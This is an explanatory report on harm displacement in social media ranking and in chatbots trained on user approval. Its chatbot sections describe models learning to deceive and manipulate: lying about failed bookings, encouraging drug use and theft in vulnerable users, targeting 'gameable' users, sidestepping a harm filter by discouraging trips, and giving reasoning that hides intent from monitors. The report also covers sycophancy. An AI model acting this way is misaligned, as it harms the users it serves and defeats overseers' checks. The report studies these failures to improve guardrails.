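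The engagement ranking showed tweets that were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets typically differ from one another), and by 0.75 among political tweets alone. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side were both 0.24 higher. The tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

The chronological feed contained only accounts that users had chosen to follow, so the extra hostility in the engagement-ranked feed was not just a result of whom they followed. Users rated the engagement ranking's tweets as a whole 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. A company that averaged the ratings over all subjects would have concluded that the engagement ranking was a small improvement.

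Milli and colleagues simulated a ranking by stated preference. They gave each of the roughly 20 tweets a person rated a score of 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, and kept the ten highest. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the feed ranked by engagement.

The reduction was one-sided, however. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility fell because the feed left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new ranking made no significant difference to how people felt about either side. A metric that counted all hostile tweets together would have shown an improvement but not the narrower range of views. This is a shift to an unmeasured effect, though only in a simulation.

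Tweets often tied because there were only three possible scores, and the simulation had broken ties at random. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer showed people more from their own side. The improvement came from combining the broader objective with a rule against a named harm, much as YouTube had done.

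The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated the problem. About half came from the engagement ranking, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce, and a platform could search far more widely for them. The audit also covered only a single moment, so producers had no chance to respond to a new objective. If people say they want tweets that flatter their side, producers will learn to supply them.

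### Removing the ranking

A chronological feed doesn't maximise predicted engagement, but it can still raise the share of abusive or untrustworthy posts that users see. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016. According to Cunningham and colleagues, those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day, but the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. In experiments in 2020, a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, while time spent on the platforms fell by 20% and 10% respectively.

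These figures allow a rough estimate of total exposure, which assumes on Facebook and Instagram that views fell in proportion to time.

| Platform | Amount seen, relative to the usual feed | Rate of the harm | Total exposure to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (marginally abusive) | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Facebook (untrustworthy) | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1.36 |
| Instagram (untrustworthy) | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.08 |

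On Twitter, users with chronological feeds saw a third less abuse in total, even though it made up a larger share of what they saw. On Facebook, they probably saw about a third more untrustworthy material despite spending less time there. A platform could judge the same change differently depending on whether it tracks the rate or the total, and neither measure covers what people did with the time they saved.

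The rates were probably higher because switching to chronological order weakened or removed the usual feeds' quality terms along with the engagement terms. The experiments therefore tested both changes at once. A platform that wants to know whether optimising for engagement causes a harm should remove the engagement terms and keep the quality terms.

When Twitter posts were shown in chronological order instead of ranked, Milli and colleagues found less anger and out-group hostility, but the company's own long-running test found a higher rate of marginally abusive posts. Both results can be right, because the two studies used different definitions in different years. Anyone who measured only one of these harms would have been confident about whether to abolish the ranking, but their conclusion would have depended on which harm they measured.

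Producers would adapt to a chronological feed too. Each new post starts at the top, so they would gain by posting more often. These experiments, like other holdout tests, couldn't show that adaptation.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Ranking by approval across opposing groups, often called bridging, directly targets the one-sidedness that Milli and colleagues found. A simple version scores a post by its approval rate in the group that likes it less. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans approve of one post, and 45% of each group approve of another. The first post has the higher average approval (50% versus 45%), but the second has the higher bridging score (45% versus 15%).

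Facebook tested a related idea on comments in 2020. Comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the test reduced engagement with bullying, among other results. Twitter used the same principle for Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, in which users write notes correcting misleading tweets. The company's researchers found that notes with support from both sides were more helpful and better at correcting false information.

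Bridging protects users only from harms that divide the chosen groups. If 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans approve of a post promoting a crash diet, the post outranks both posts in the example. It would do even better if the platform had just removed competing partisan posts.

The largest independent test of bridging in feeds so far is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026). They installed a browser extension for 9,386 Americans and altered their desktop feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. The extension sent posts to the researchers' server, which returned a new ranking, with the same half-second delay for everyone so that speed wouldn't affect the comparison. The study randomly assigned people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

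- raising posts that a classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- raising those posts and lowering insults, moral outrage and similar material;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of each party;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would find valuable ("Diverse Approval");
- adding news from 95 credible sources of varied political leanings.

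The researchers pooled the five alternatives, as they had planned. Hostility between parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 and on Reddit by 0.2. The rise on X is evidence against the assumption that every existing feed already captures as much attention as possible.

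The effect on hostility is fragile. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, and with ten primary outcomes, one chance result at the usual 5% level is fairly likely. Still, every alternative moved hostility in the same direction, and other experiments have found effects of a similar size. Diverse Approval, the version closest to cross-group ranking, had no significant effect on hostility by itself and reduced time on X.

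Users' experiences also worsened, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covered meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting events and posts that seemed bad for the world. The added news reduced hostility by 0.044 but worsened the index by 0.068. A team that measured only polarisation would have counted it as the most successful of the five. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may upset people, or that the additions may have displaced posts they valued. The news also did not improve people's knowledge of current events.

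One classifier shows how such an objective could go wrong at scale. The researchers had planned to reward nuance, but dropped that classifier because it mostly detected how long a comment was. On a platform that used it, producers could have gained reach by padding their posts. A browser extension on a few thousand computers gives producers no reason to do this or to write more constructively. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because producers would then have a reason to write constructively. That is reasonable if the classifiers measure constructive writing, but not if producers find an easier way to score well on them.

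### Lowering partisan hostility directly

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. One experiment moved flagged posts down the feed, and another added more of them. The study lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline, and 1,256 people completed it.

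Moving hostile posts down made people 2.11 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Adding hostile posts made people 2.48 points cooler. Lower exposure also reduced anger by 5.05 points and sadness by 3.68 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. The peer-reviewed version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in 2025. Northeastern University gives its effects as about two points in each direction.

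In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time, likes or shares. People who saw fewer hostile posts shared and liked slightly less, however, and such a small study could have missed a modest loss of engagement. The flagged posts made up about a tenth of the typical feed, so other posts had to take their places. The researchers measured feelings and engagement, but not whether the replacements were false or harmful in other ways.

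The experiment demoted posts using a list of eight attitudes, on top of X's existing objective. It therefore offers no evidence that a broader objective works better than a penalty, and neither do the results of Stray and colleagues. In their study, raising constructive posts had no significant effect on polarisation by itself. Raising constructive posts and lowering hostile ones together did have a significant effect, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. A chronological feed left polarisation unchanged in the 2020 experiments and in a 2026 study of X that Stray and colleagues cite.

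### When recommendations change what people want

All these objectives treat users' preferences as fixed while the system chooses posts. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show that this can make a penalty for harm useless. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but a user who rejects its recommendations chooses something elsewhere and may choose a harmful one. Let c be the chance that the user clicks a recommendation and h the chance that a choice made elsewhere is harmful. The chance of harm is then (1 − c)h, and the platform maximises

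c − λ(1 − c)h = (1 + λh)c − λh

where λ is the size of the penalty. If h is fixed, the right-hand side is largest when c is largest, whatever the value of λ. The platform recommends exactly what it would have recommended with no penalty at all.

The result changes if recommendations affect tastes. In the model, each choice moves a user's preferences slightly towards the chosen item, while their original tastes pull them back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users click film A 80% of the time and film B 78%. Over months, A gives people a taste for extreme violence, so h becomes 40% with A but 20% with B. The chance of harm is 8% with A and 4.4% with B, so B is the better choice if λ is above about 0.56. A system that assumes h is the same for both will choose A however large λ is.

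The system has to account for how a recommendation will change the user's tastes before making it. Updating the user's profile now and then is not enough. Chee and colleagues consider a system that picks the best recommendations for current tastes, works out where tastes will settle, and repeats. They prove that its result can be worse than the best policy's by any amount, because it still leaves out the penalty each time it picks.

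They tested this with real film ratings and simulated changes in taste, for 100 users and the 100 most-rated films in each of five genres. Harmful films were those with a "severe" rating for violence, drugs or another category in the parental guide on IMDb, a film database. Their policy reduced the chance of harm by 15–31% and increased clicks in every genre, compared with a policy that ignored changing tastes. The size of the benefit depends on assumptions about how quickly tastes change, which they did not test on people.

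This approach needs a list of harmful items, so it can't protect against unlisted harms. It does identify a kind of displacement that a two-week launch test will miss, because the recommendations look harmless and the damage appears in what people later choose.

### How much a new objective reduces displacement

The three-tactic example from the discussion of predicting shifts can show how changing the objective compares with a ban. Tactics x and y are harmful, z is harmless, and engagement is 3√x + 2√y + √z. Halving a tactic's coefficient represents an objective that gives that tactic half as much credit. In the last two columns, one unit of x does 1 unit of harm, and one unit of y does either 1 or 2.

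| Change | Effort on x | Effort on y | Effort on z | Harm if y is as bad as x | Harm if y is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 29% | 7% | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| Ban x | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| New objective halves credit for x only | 31% | 55% | 14% | 0.86 | 1.41 |
| New objective halves credit for x and y | 53% | 24% | 24% | 0.76 | 1.00 |

An objective that halves the credit for both harmful tactics does better than a ban in both columns, even though more than half of the effort still goes to x. It causes no displacement, because y falls too. But an objective that discounts only x acts like a partial ban and nearly doubles y. The result depends on whether the new objective gives less credit to unlisted harms.

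Facebook's "worth your time" test fits the last row best, because misinformation fell even though it wasn't part of the question. The stated-preference ranking on Twitter is closer to the row above, because it ranked attacks on the reader's own side lower but not attacks on the other side. Neither comparison is exact, and no platform has published a long-term test of a new objective that tracked a wide range of harms and left producers free to respond.

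An objective's definition also suggests where to look for the remaining harm. After switching to satisfaction ratings, designers should check a sample of highly rated videos for falsehoods and for damage that viewers don't notice. After switching to cross-group approval, they should sample popular non-political posts that please both sides, such as diet advice. In both cases, the content most worth checking scores highest on the new objective, so it will appear as a success on the company's own dashboard.

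## Constraining a chatbot trained on user approval

A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, whereas YouTube's satisfaction score can only rank videos that producers have already made. Training a chatbot on users' approval can therefore teach it a tactic that works on only one kind of user. Companies have commercial reasons to train this way, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free to collect, paid raters are expensive, and people may use a chatbot more if they like its answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this training does to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The result is early and comes from small models and simulated users, but the study compares training with and without several guardrails.

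### The training loop

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10, following instructions about what that user liked.

Training treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples, as if users had clicked thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative examples. Each update made the chatbot more likely to respond as it had in the positive examples and less likely to respond as it had in the negative ones. The chatbot then talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs data because it needs only good and bad examples, not two answers to the same question.

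Williams and colleagues ran this loop in four settings:

- **Therapy:** users describe a harmful habit or urge, such as gambling, theft or violence, and like answers that support it.
- **Advice:** users are unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. If they go ahead, they have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- **Booking:** users want a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, and only the chatbot can see the error.
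- **Politics:** users ask about political topics and prefer answers that match their ideology.

Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it behaved harmfully in all four settings. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist was considering taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. In the advice setting, it left out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

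In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, question whether the user should make the trip, or ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

The loop reached these tactics through random sampling, even though safety training had made openly harmful answers rare. Williams and colleagues suggest that the loop builds on small differences between acceptable answers. If a more encouraging answer gets a slightly better rating, the next version of the chatbot will be slightly more encouraging on average, and some of its answers will go further.

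The researchers instructed the simulated booking users to dislike errors, and told the chatbot in its instructions that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them. The results therefore show what training does if some people reward a lie, but they don't measure how often real people do.

Real users could approve of harmful answers for several reasons, and each suggests a different remedy. Some people like having their views confirmed. Others rate an answer before its consequences appear, so a company could ask them to rate it again weeks later. In the booking setting, users can't see what the chatbot did. If they were shown the error, lying about it would no longer win their approval. A few people may deliberately give misleading ratings to encourage harmful behaviour.

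### Targeting a small group of users

Not everyone in a therapy conversation would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. The chatbot can get positive feedback from "gameable" users by giving responses that harm them. For example, in the overspending conversations, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, while the others wanted it to tell them not to. The chatbot also received notes on each user, as if from earlier conversations. These described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

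Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm when talking to them and to behave properly with everyone else. The researchers also tested a similar model, trained with 10% gameable users, on two versions of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to get through the week. The versions differed only in their character traits. The chatbot told the one with a dependent personality to take a small hit and helped the other look for alternatives.

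A small group can have this much influence because the chatbot gets the highest total rating by giving each group what that group rewards. Choosing only extreme examples can add to the effect. Suppose a company uses the best-rated sixteenth (6.25%) of all conversations as positive examples, and gameable users take part in 2% of conversations. If those users give the highest ratings, their conversations will make up as much as 32% of the positive examples (2 ÷ 6.25).

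The chatbot also has to be able to tell who is gameable. Suppose a harmful answer raises the rating by g points with a gameable user and lowers it by l points with anyone else. Let p be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot has read about them. The harmful answer raises the expected rating if

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l/(g + l)

If g and l are equal, p must be above one half. When half of all users are gameable, any clue that is more common among gameable users than among others is enough. When only 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A note describing someone as overly dependent on the chatbot could be that informative, but a hesitant first message probably isn't.

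Williams and colleagues tested weaker clues to which users were gameable, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target gameable users faster than it had from notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained chatbot more careful at first. When the groups' opening messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled to tell them apart after one message but not after two. When the opening messages were identical, it had only the rest of the conversation to go on and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

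These results with weak clues may not hold when gameable users are rare, because a harmful answer is then more likely to lose approval if the chatbot can't tell users apart. Keeping stored notes about users out of training would therefore remove the strongest clue, though a chatbot could still learn about someone during a long conversation. Paid raters give similar protection because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

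The 2% is a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real users are gameable. But even 2% of the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* would be 10 million people.

### Adding safety examples

As a first guardrail, Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into every round of training. These examples came from two public collections in which people had marked the better of two answers. The examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

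One likely reason is that the safety examples and the user feedback applied to different situations. The safety examples teach a chatbot to answer ordinary requests safely, which this one already did, and they probably include few conversations with a user described as dependent on the chatbot's guidance. A model that can tell the two situations apart can fit both the safety examples and the feedback by behaving safely in general and harmfully with gameable users.

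### Filtering the conversations

The second guardrail was a filter on the training data. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and vetoed it if the chatbot's answers were harmful, whatever the user's rating. The researchers compared four versions:

- a short general instruction to identify harmful answers;
- a long list of principles, covering matters such as honesty, discrimination and medical advice;
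- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2;
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations added to the negative examples instead of thrown away.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. The benefits of the finer harm score and the negative examples didn't add up when the two were combined.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge could have caught this, because it could see the error and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. Made-up ratings can illustrate why the chatbot learned this tactic.

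| Answer after a failed booking | User's rating (invented) | Does the filter catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says the booking succeeded | 9 | Usually |
| Questions whether the trip is a good idea | 6 | Often not |
| Admits the error | 3 | No need |

Training favours the lie unless the filter blocks it. Discouraging the trip is then the best option left, which makes it the nearest unblocked strategy. The designers could try to describe that tactic to the judge too, but the chatbot might then ask for more details, the third tactic it had already learned. They could instead change the ratings. If users could see the error, the lie would lose its advantage and an honest answer might rate best.

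This is clear evidence of displacement, though only in a simulation. The researchers trained the same model on the same task with and without the filter, and measured lying and discouragement separately each time. If they had measured only lying, the filter would have appeared to work.

It is less certain whether users were worse off. Someone who believes a false confirmation may arrive at an airport without a ticket, while someone the chatbot talked out of a trip loses only the trip. In the three-tactic example, a ban increased total harm only when the replacement was clearly worse than the original, and discouragement doesn't seem clearly worse than lying. Its main disadvantage is that it is harder to detect. Williams and colleagues point out that users would probably have discovered the lie eventually.

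The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. The judge removed most of the harmful conversations from the training data, but the chatbot could still learn to give harmful answers from the borderline ones that remained.

Suppose the filter vetoes any answer with a harm score above 2. Among the answers that pass, those scoring 1.8 please gameable users more than those scoring 1.2, so the update favours them. The next version of the chatbot then writes some answers that score 2.5. The filter discards these, but that doesn't make the chatbot less likely to write them again. As the chatbot moves further in the same direction, the filter discards more of its answers. In most settings the judge vetoed a large share of all conversations. Adding vetoed conversations to the negative examples does discourage them, but that version wasn't clearly better either.

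The surviving harm is the one the filter names, so this isn't displacement. In the advice setting, the harm survived because the judge often missed subtle encouragement. A designer who saw only that harm remained after filtering could easily confuse these cases, which need different remedies. A better judge would help with advice. In therapy, the judge already detected most of the harm, so the designer would have to change which answers get high ratings.

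### Tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models three standard tests. The first compares a model's accuracy on 1,070 quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user thinks the answer is. The second measures whether the model praises an argument, poem or piece of mathematics more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures how toxic the model's completions are when it finishes 400 partial sentences, 25 times each.

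Training on gameable feedback often made no difference to test scores, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model. The tests don't include the notes that triggered its harmful behaviour, so the model answered the test questions like any other request. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's test scores but hardly improved its behaviour in therapy conversations, so a company that judged this guardrail by the tests would have kept it.

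Asking the chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help much either. In the most extreme case, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, yet only one of 20 answers advised against taking it. In its written reasoning, the chatbot nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the notes, even though its training had never included written reasoning. A monitor that looked for openly stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases. The prompt for this test was extreme, though, because it repeatedly pushed the chatbot to justify its goals.

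A judge model given conversations like those in training could detect the overt harm in the therapy and political settings, but it often missed the subtler harm in the other two. Outsiders can't easily run this check because only the developer knows what the training conversations looked like.

### How far the results apply

Llama-3-8B is a small model, but the researchers found the same pattern in the Gemma-2 family, up to a version with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The behaviour also spread between tasks, as when a model trained only on advice conversations consistently lied about bookings.

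Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the models significantly more harmful than training on one or two. Williams and colleagues blame their training method and expect better methods to produce more effective manipulation. That is plausible, since a stronger optimiser finds more of the tactics that earn high ratings. But developers can also use stronger judge models, which might detect the discouraging answers that GPT-4o-mini missed. Experiments with a single judge model can't show whether better training or better judging would have the larger effect.

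The researchers did not involve real users, partly because exposing people to such a chatbot raises ethical problems. They cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators. That study used factual and coding questions, so it supports the general mechanism but not the claim that chatbots target vulnerable people.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

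Users can also reward a model by choosing its message over a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win such contests in three tasks: selling Amazon products, writing campaign statements for real US congressional candidates, and writing social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

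In training, a model wrote two messages about the same item. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different biographies, who each gave their thoughts and chose a message. One method trained the model to write more like the winning message. A second method did the same and also trained the model to predict what the audience had thought. GPT-4o checked the test messages for harm.

In the table below, extra wins are the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%. The other figures are the share of messages the judge flagged. Where a cell has two numbers, the first comes from training on winners alone and the second from training on winners and thoughts.

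| Task and harm | Model | Extra wins | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.08 / 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 6.26 / 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 2.41 / 3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.16 / 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% |
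| Elections: populist rhetoric | Qwen | 2.41 / 3.04 | 26.69% | 30.01% / 29.87% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | Llama | 4.16 / 4.87 | 23.02% | 24.45% / 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 5.44 / 7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.82 / 2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | Qwen | 5.44 / 7.51 | 1.60% | 1.69% / 1.86% |
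| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | Llama | 2.82 / 2.43 | 0.98% | 1.24% / 1.37% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Some of the false details were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was "at least 78".

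The percentages in the paper's summary make the changes look larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, about three more per hundred. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. After training on winners alone, Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57%, from about 9 to 15 flagged pitches out of 1,024. A difference that small could be due to chance, and sales barely rose.

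El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of biographies. The trained models won about as many contests as before or more, but the harms changed. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, while election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%. Social media disinformation rose by 9% on average, because a 77% rise in one case outweighed falls in the other three. So models can win more often without producing more disinformation, and the harms that grow depend on what the audience rewards.

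In one test, real people compared sales pitches by the trained Llama model with pitches by the original. They chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the gain in simulation. This suggests that the simulated customers' preferences were realistic for sales, but the test didn't cover elections or social media, or measure whether false claims caused the preference. Real buyers can return a product that doesn't match its description, and El and Zou note that real users may penalise invented claims that a simulated audience can't check.

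The results show that an instruction to be truthful can be too weak a safeguard. They don't show displacement, because the study compared models before and after training, not training with and without the instruction.

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task because of its subject. They found no comparable limit on training for sales or social media engagement. A political campaign could still use an open model, as the study did for its election messages.

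### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows how relying on user approval can distort a company's tests as well as its training. According to OpenAI, both the new reward signal and the small user trial before launch used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The trial also used people's choices between two answers and how much they used the model. If people like flattery, training on their clicks will make the model flatter them more, and the model will then do better in a trial based on the same clicks. The trial could have been an independent check only if it had measured something that the training didn't reward.

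The safety tests OpenAI could use to block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though the company also checked answers about suicide and health. It used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to block a launch. Staff had previously discussed sycophancy as a risk in this model, but during hands-on testing some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

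OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately, including changes to memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The company saw cases where stored memories about a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. This is weak evidence that personal information matters in a real product, as it did in the simulations.

The update reached all its intended users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm but left the trained behaviour in place. Restoring the previous version then took about a day.

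According to OpenAI, the model became sycophantic because the update reduced the influence of the reward signal that had restrained sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't describe blocking another harm that the model then replaced with flattery, so its account doesn't describe a case of displacement.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, which adds one more named harm to the list it checks. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if users in a trial liked the model and the only evidence was testers' judgement. The second promise goes further because testers can object to a model without naming the harm. But it works only if the company acts on a vague objection when its other figures look good, which it did not do in April.

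### Emotional reliance and companion apps

A chatbot that flatters less can still keep people's approval by making them depend on it emotionally. In May 2025 OpenAI said it was researching emotional reliance and mirroring but had not yet made this work part of its launch process. It had also learned how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier.

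Clicks on single answers detect reliance poorly, because reliance builds up over many conversations and each answer may be pleasant. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The therapy experiments hint at the same problem. In one example, the chatbot listed keeping the user coming back as a reason to support his drug use in its written reasoning. In another, it described building a "strong and dependent relationship" with a woman who overspent. The training rewarded single answers, with no extra reward for return visits. The model may have picked up these phrases from the users' notes, which mentioned dependence, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. The examples show what a monitor might look for, but they aren't evidence that the training selected for reliance.

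Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have stronger reasons to encourage attachment. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One case involved a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Another involved a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on the app Chai. Screenshots of his conversations looked consistent with the behaviour in the experiments. The company behind Chai had published a paper on training chatbots for engagement.

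This doesn't establish that the training caused either case. Many companies don't disclose how they train their chatbots, so other platforms may use the same methods without such incidents. Companion apps may also attract more people who are already vulnerable. The cases don't show displacement either, because a missing guardrail would explain them equally well.

OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could make its own chatbot more likely to shift to harms that the tests don't measure. If OpenAI penalised flattery but kept rewarding approval, training would favour whatever else pleased users. An update that encouraged emotional reliance instead of flattering users could have passed both the new tests and the user trial under the launch process that OpenAI described in May 2025.

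## Detecting a shift to a harm nobody listed

No company can write a launch test for every behaviour that might replace a blocked one. It can still notice an unexpected shift if it collects broad evidence before a guardrail takes effect. The procedure has six steps:

1. Before the launch, save a random sample of what users see, or of a chatbot's conversations, and survey users about their experience.
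2. Launch the guardrail for most users and keep a holdout without it.
3. Ask both groups about their recent experience, starting with an open question that names no harm.
4. Read a sample of complaints and other free-text reports from both groups.
5. Find out what took the place of the blocked items, and have people label it without telling them which group it came from.
6. Compare total harm in the two groups, including harm that the guardrail itself causes, as well as the harm it names.

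A company needs to save a sample of posts before the launch because it can't collect one afterward. If staff discover a new harm a year later, they can label the saved posts to see whether the harm was already there. Comparing the saved sample with later ones also captures how producers respond to the launch, which a holdout test understates.

### Why counts of rule violations are not enough

Meta often describes its progress in terms of prevalence, the share of views going to content that breaks its rules. If a feed replaces a banned post with a permitted one that does the same damage, prevalence falls and the guardrail looks successful.

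Arturo Bejar led safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that well over 90% of the problems people reported to Facebook before 2015 didn't break its rules. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outside observers.

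The gap was still there in 2021, when Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg about it (*Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Bejar, 2023). He wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. At those rates, about 2 of every 10,000 people with a bad experience would see the content removed. As an example, he described his 16-year-old daughter, who posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen". The comment upset her deeply but did not come close to breaking a rule.

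Prevalence is a share of views and the survey counts people, so the difference between them doesn't prove that the rules are too narrow. In an invented example, 1 view in 2,000 is of a post that breaks a rule, and each user sees 1,500 posts a week. If the forbidden posts reach users at random, the chance of seeing at least one in a week is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,500, or 53%. A prevalence of 0.05% and a survey figure of 51% could therefore both be accurate even if every bad experience involved a forbidden post.

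To find out how much harm its rules miss, Meta would have to ask users which posts upset them and check those posts against the rules. Bejar told Zuckerberg that the company didn't know how much of the content that people experienced as harassment, racism or misinformation broke its rules. The documents show that the team behind TRIPS, Meta's regular survey of such experiences, hoped to link answers to particular posts within two years.

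### Asking people what happened

In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran a broader survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, which it describes in slides that became a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). Staff drew 22 issues from every channel through which users gave feedback, whereas TRIPS concentrated on experiences that broke the rules. Each person answered questions about five randomly chosen issues. The possible answers were "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" and "No". The middle answer makes people less likely to report older events as recent. Almost 240,000 users took part, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*.

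The survey also covered a holdout group of users who didn't get the changes made that half-year by the teams working on well-being. Users with the changes were less likely to report seeing violent or disturbing images or having trouble posting, but more likely to have concerns about how Instagram used their data. A survey can reveal an unintended change in this way, though the slides don't give a cause for this one.

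However, if no team was working on an issue, the survey asked about it only among users who had the changes, not the holdout. This was a serious gap because a guardrail could have made one of those issues worse without the comparison showing it, and displacement is most likely to go unnoticed in neglected issues. The holdout should get every question, even if that leaves fewer answers to each.

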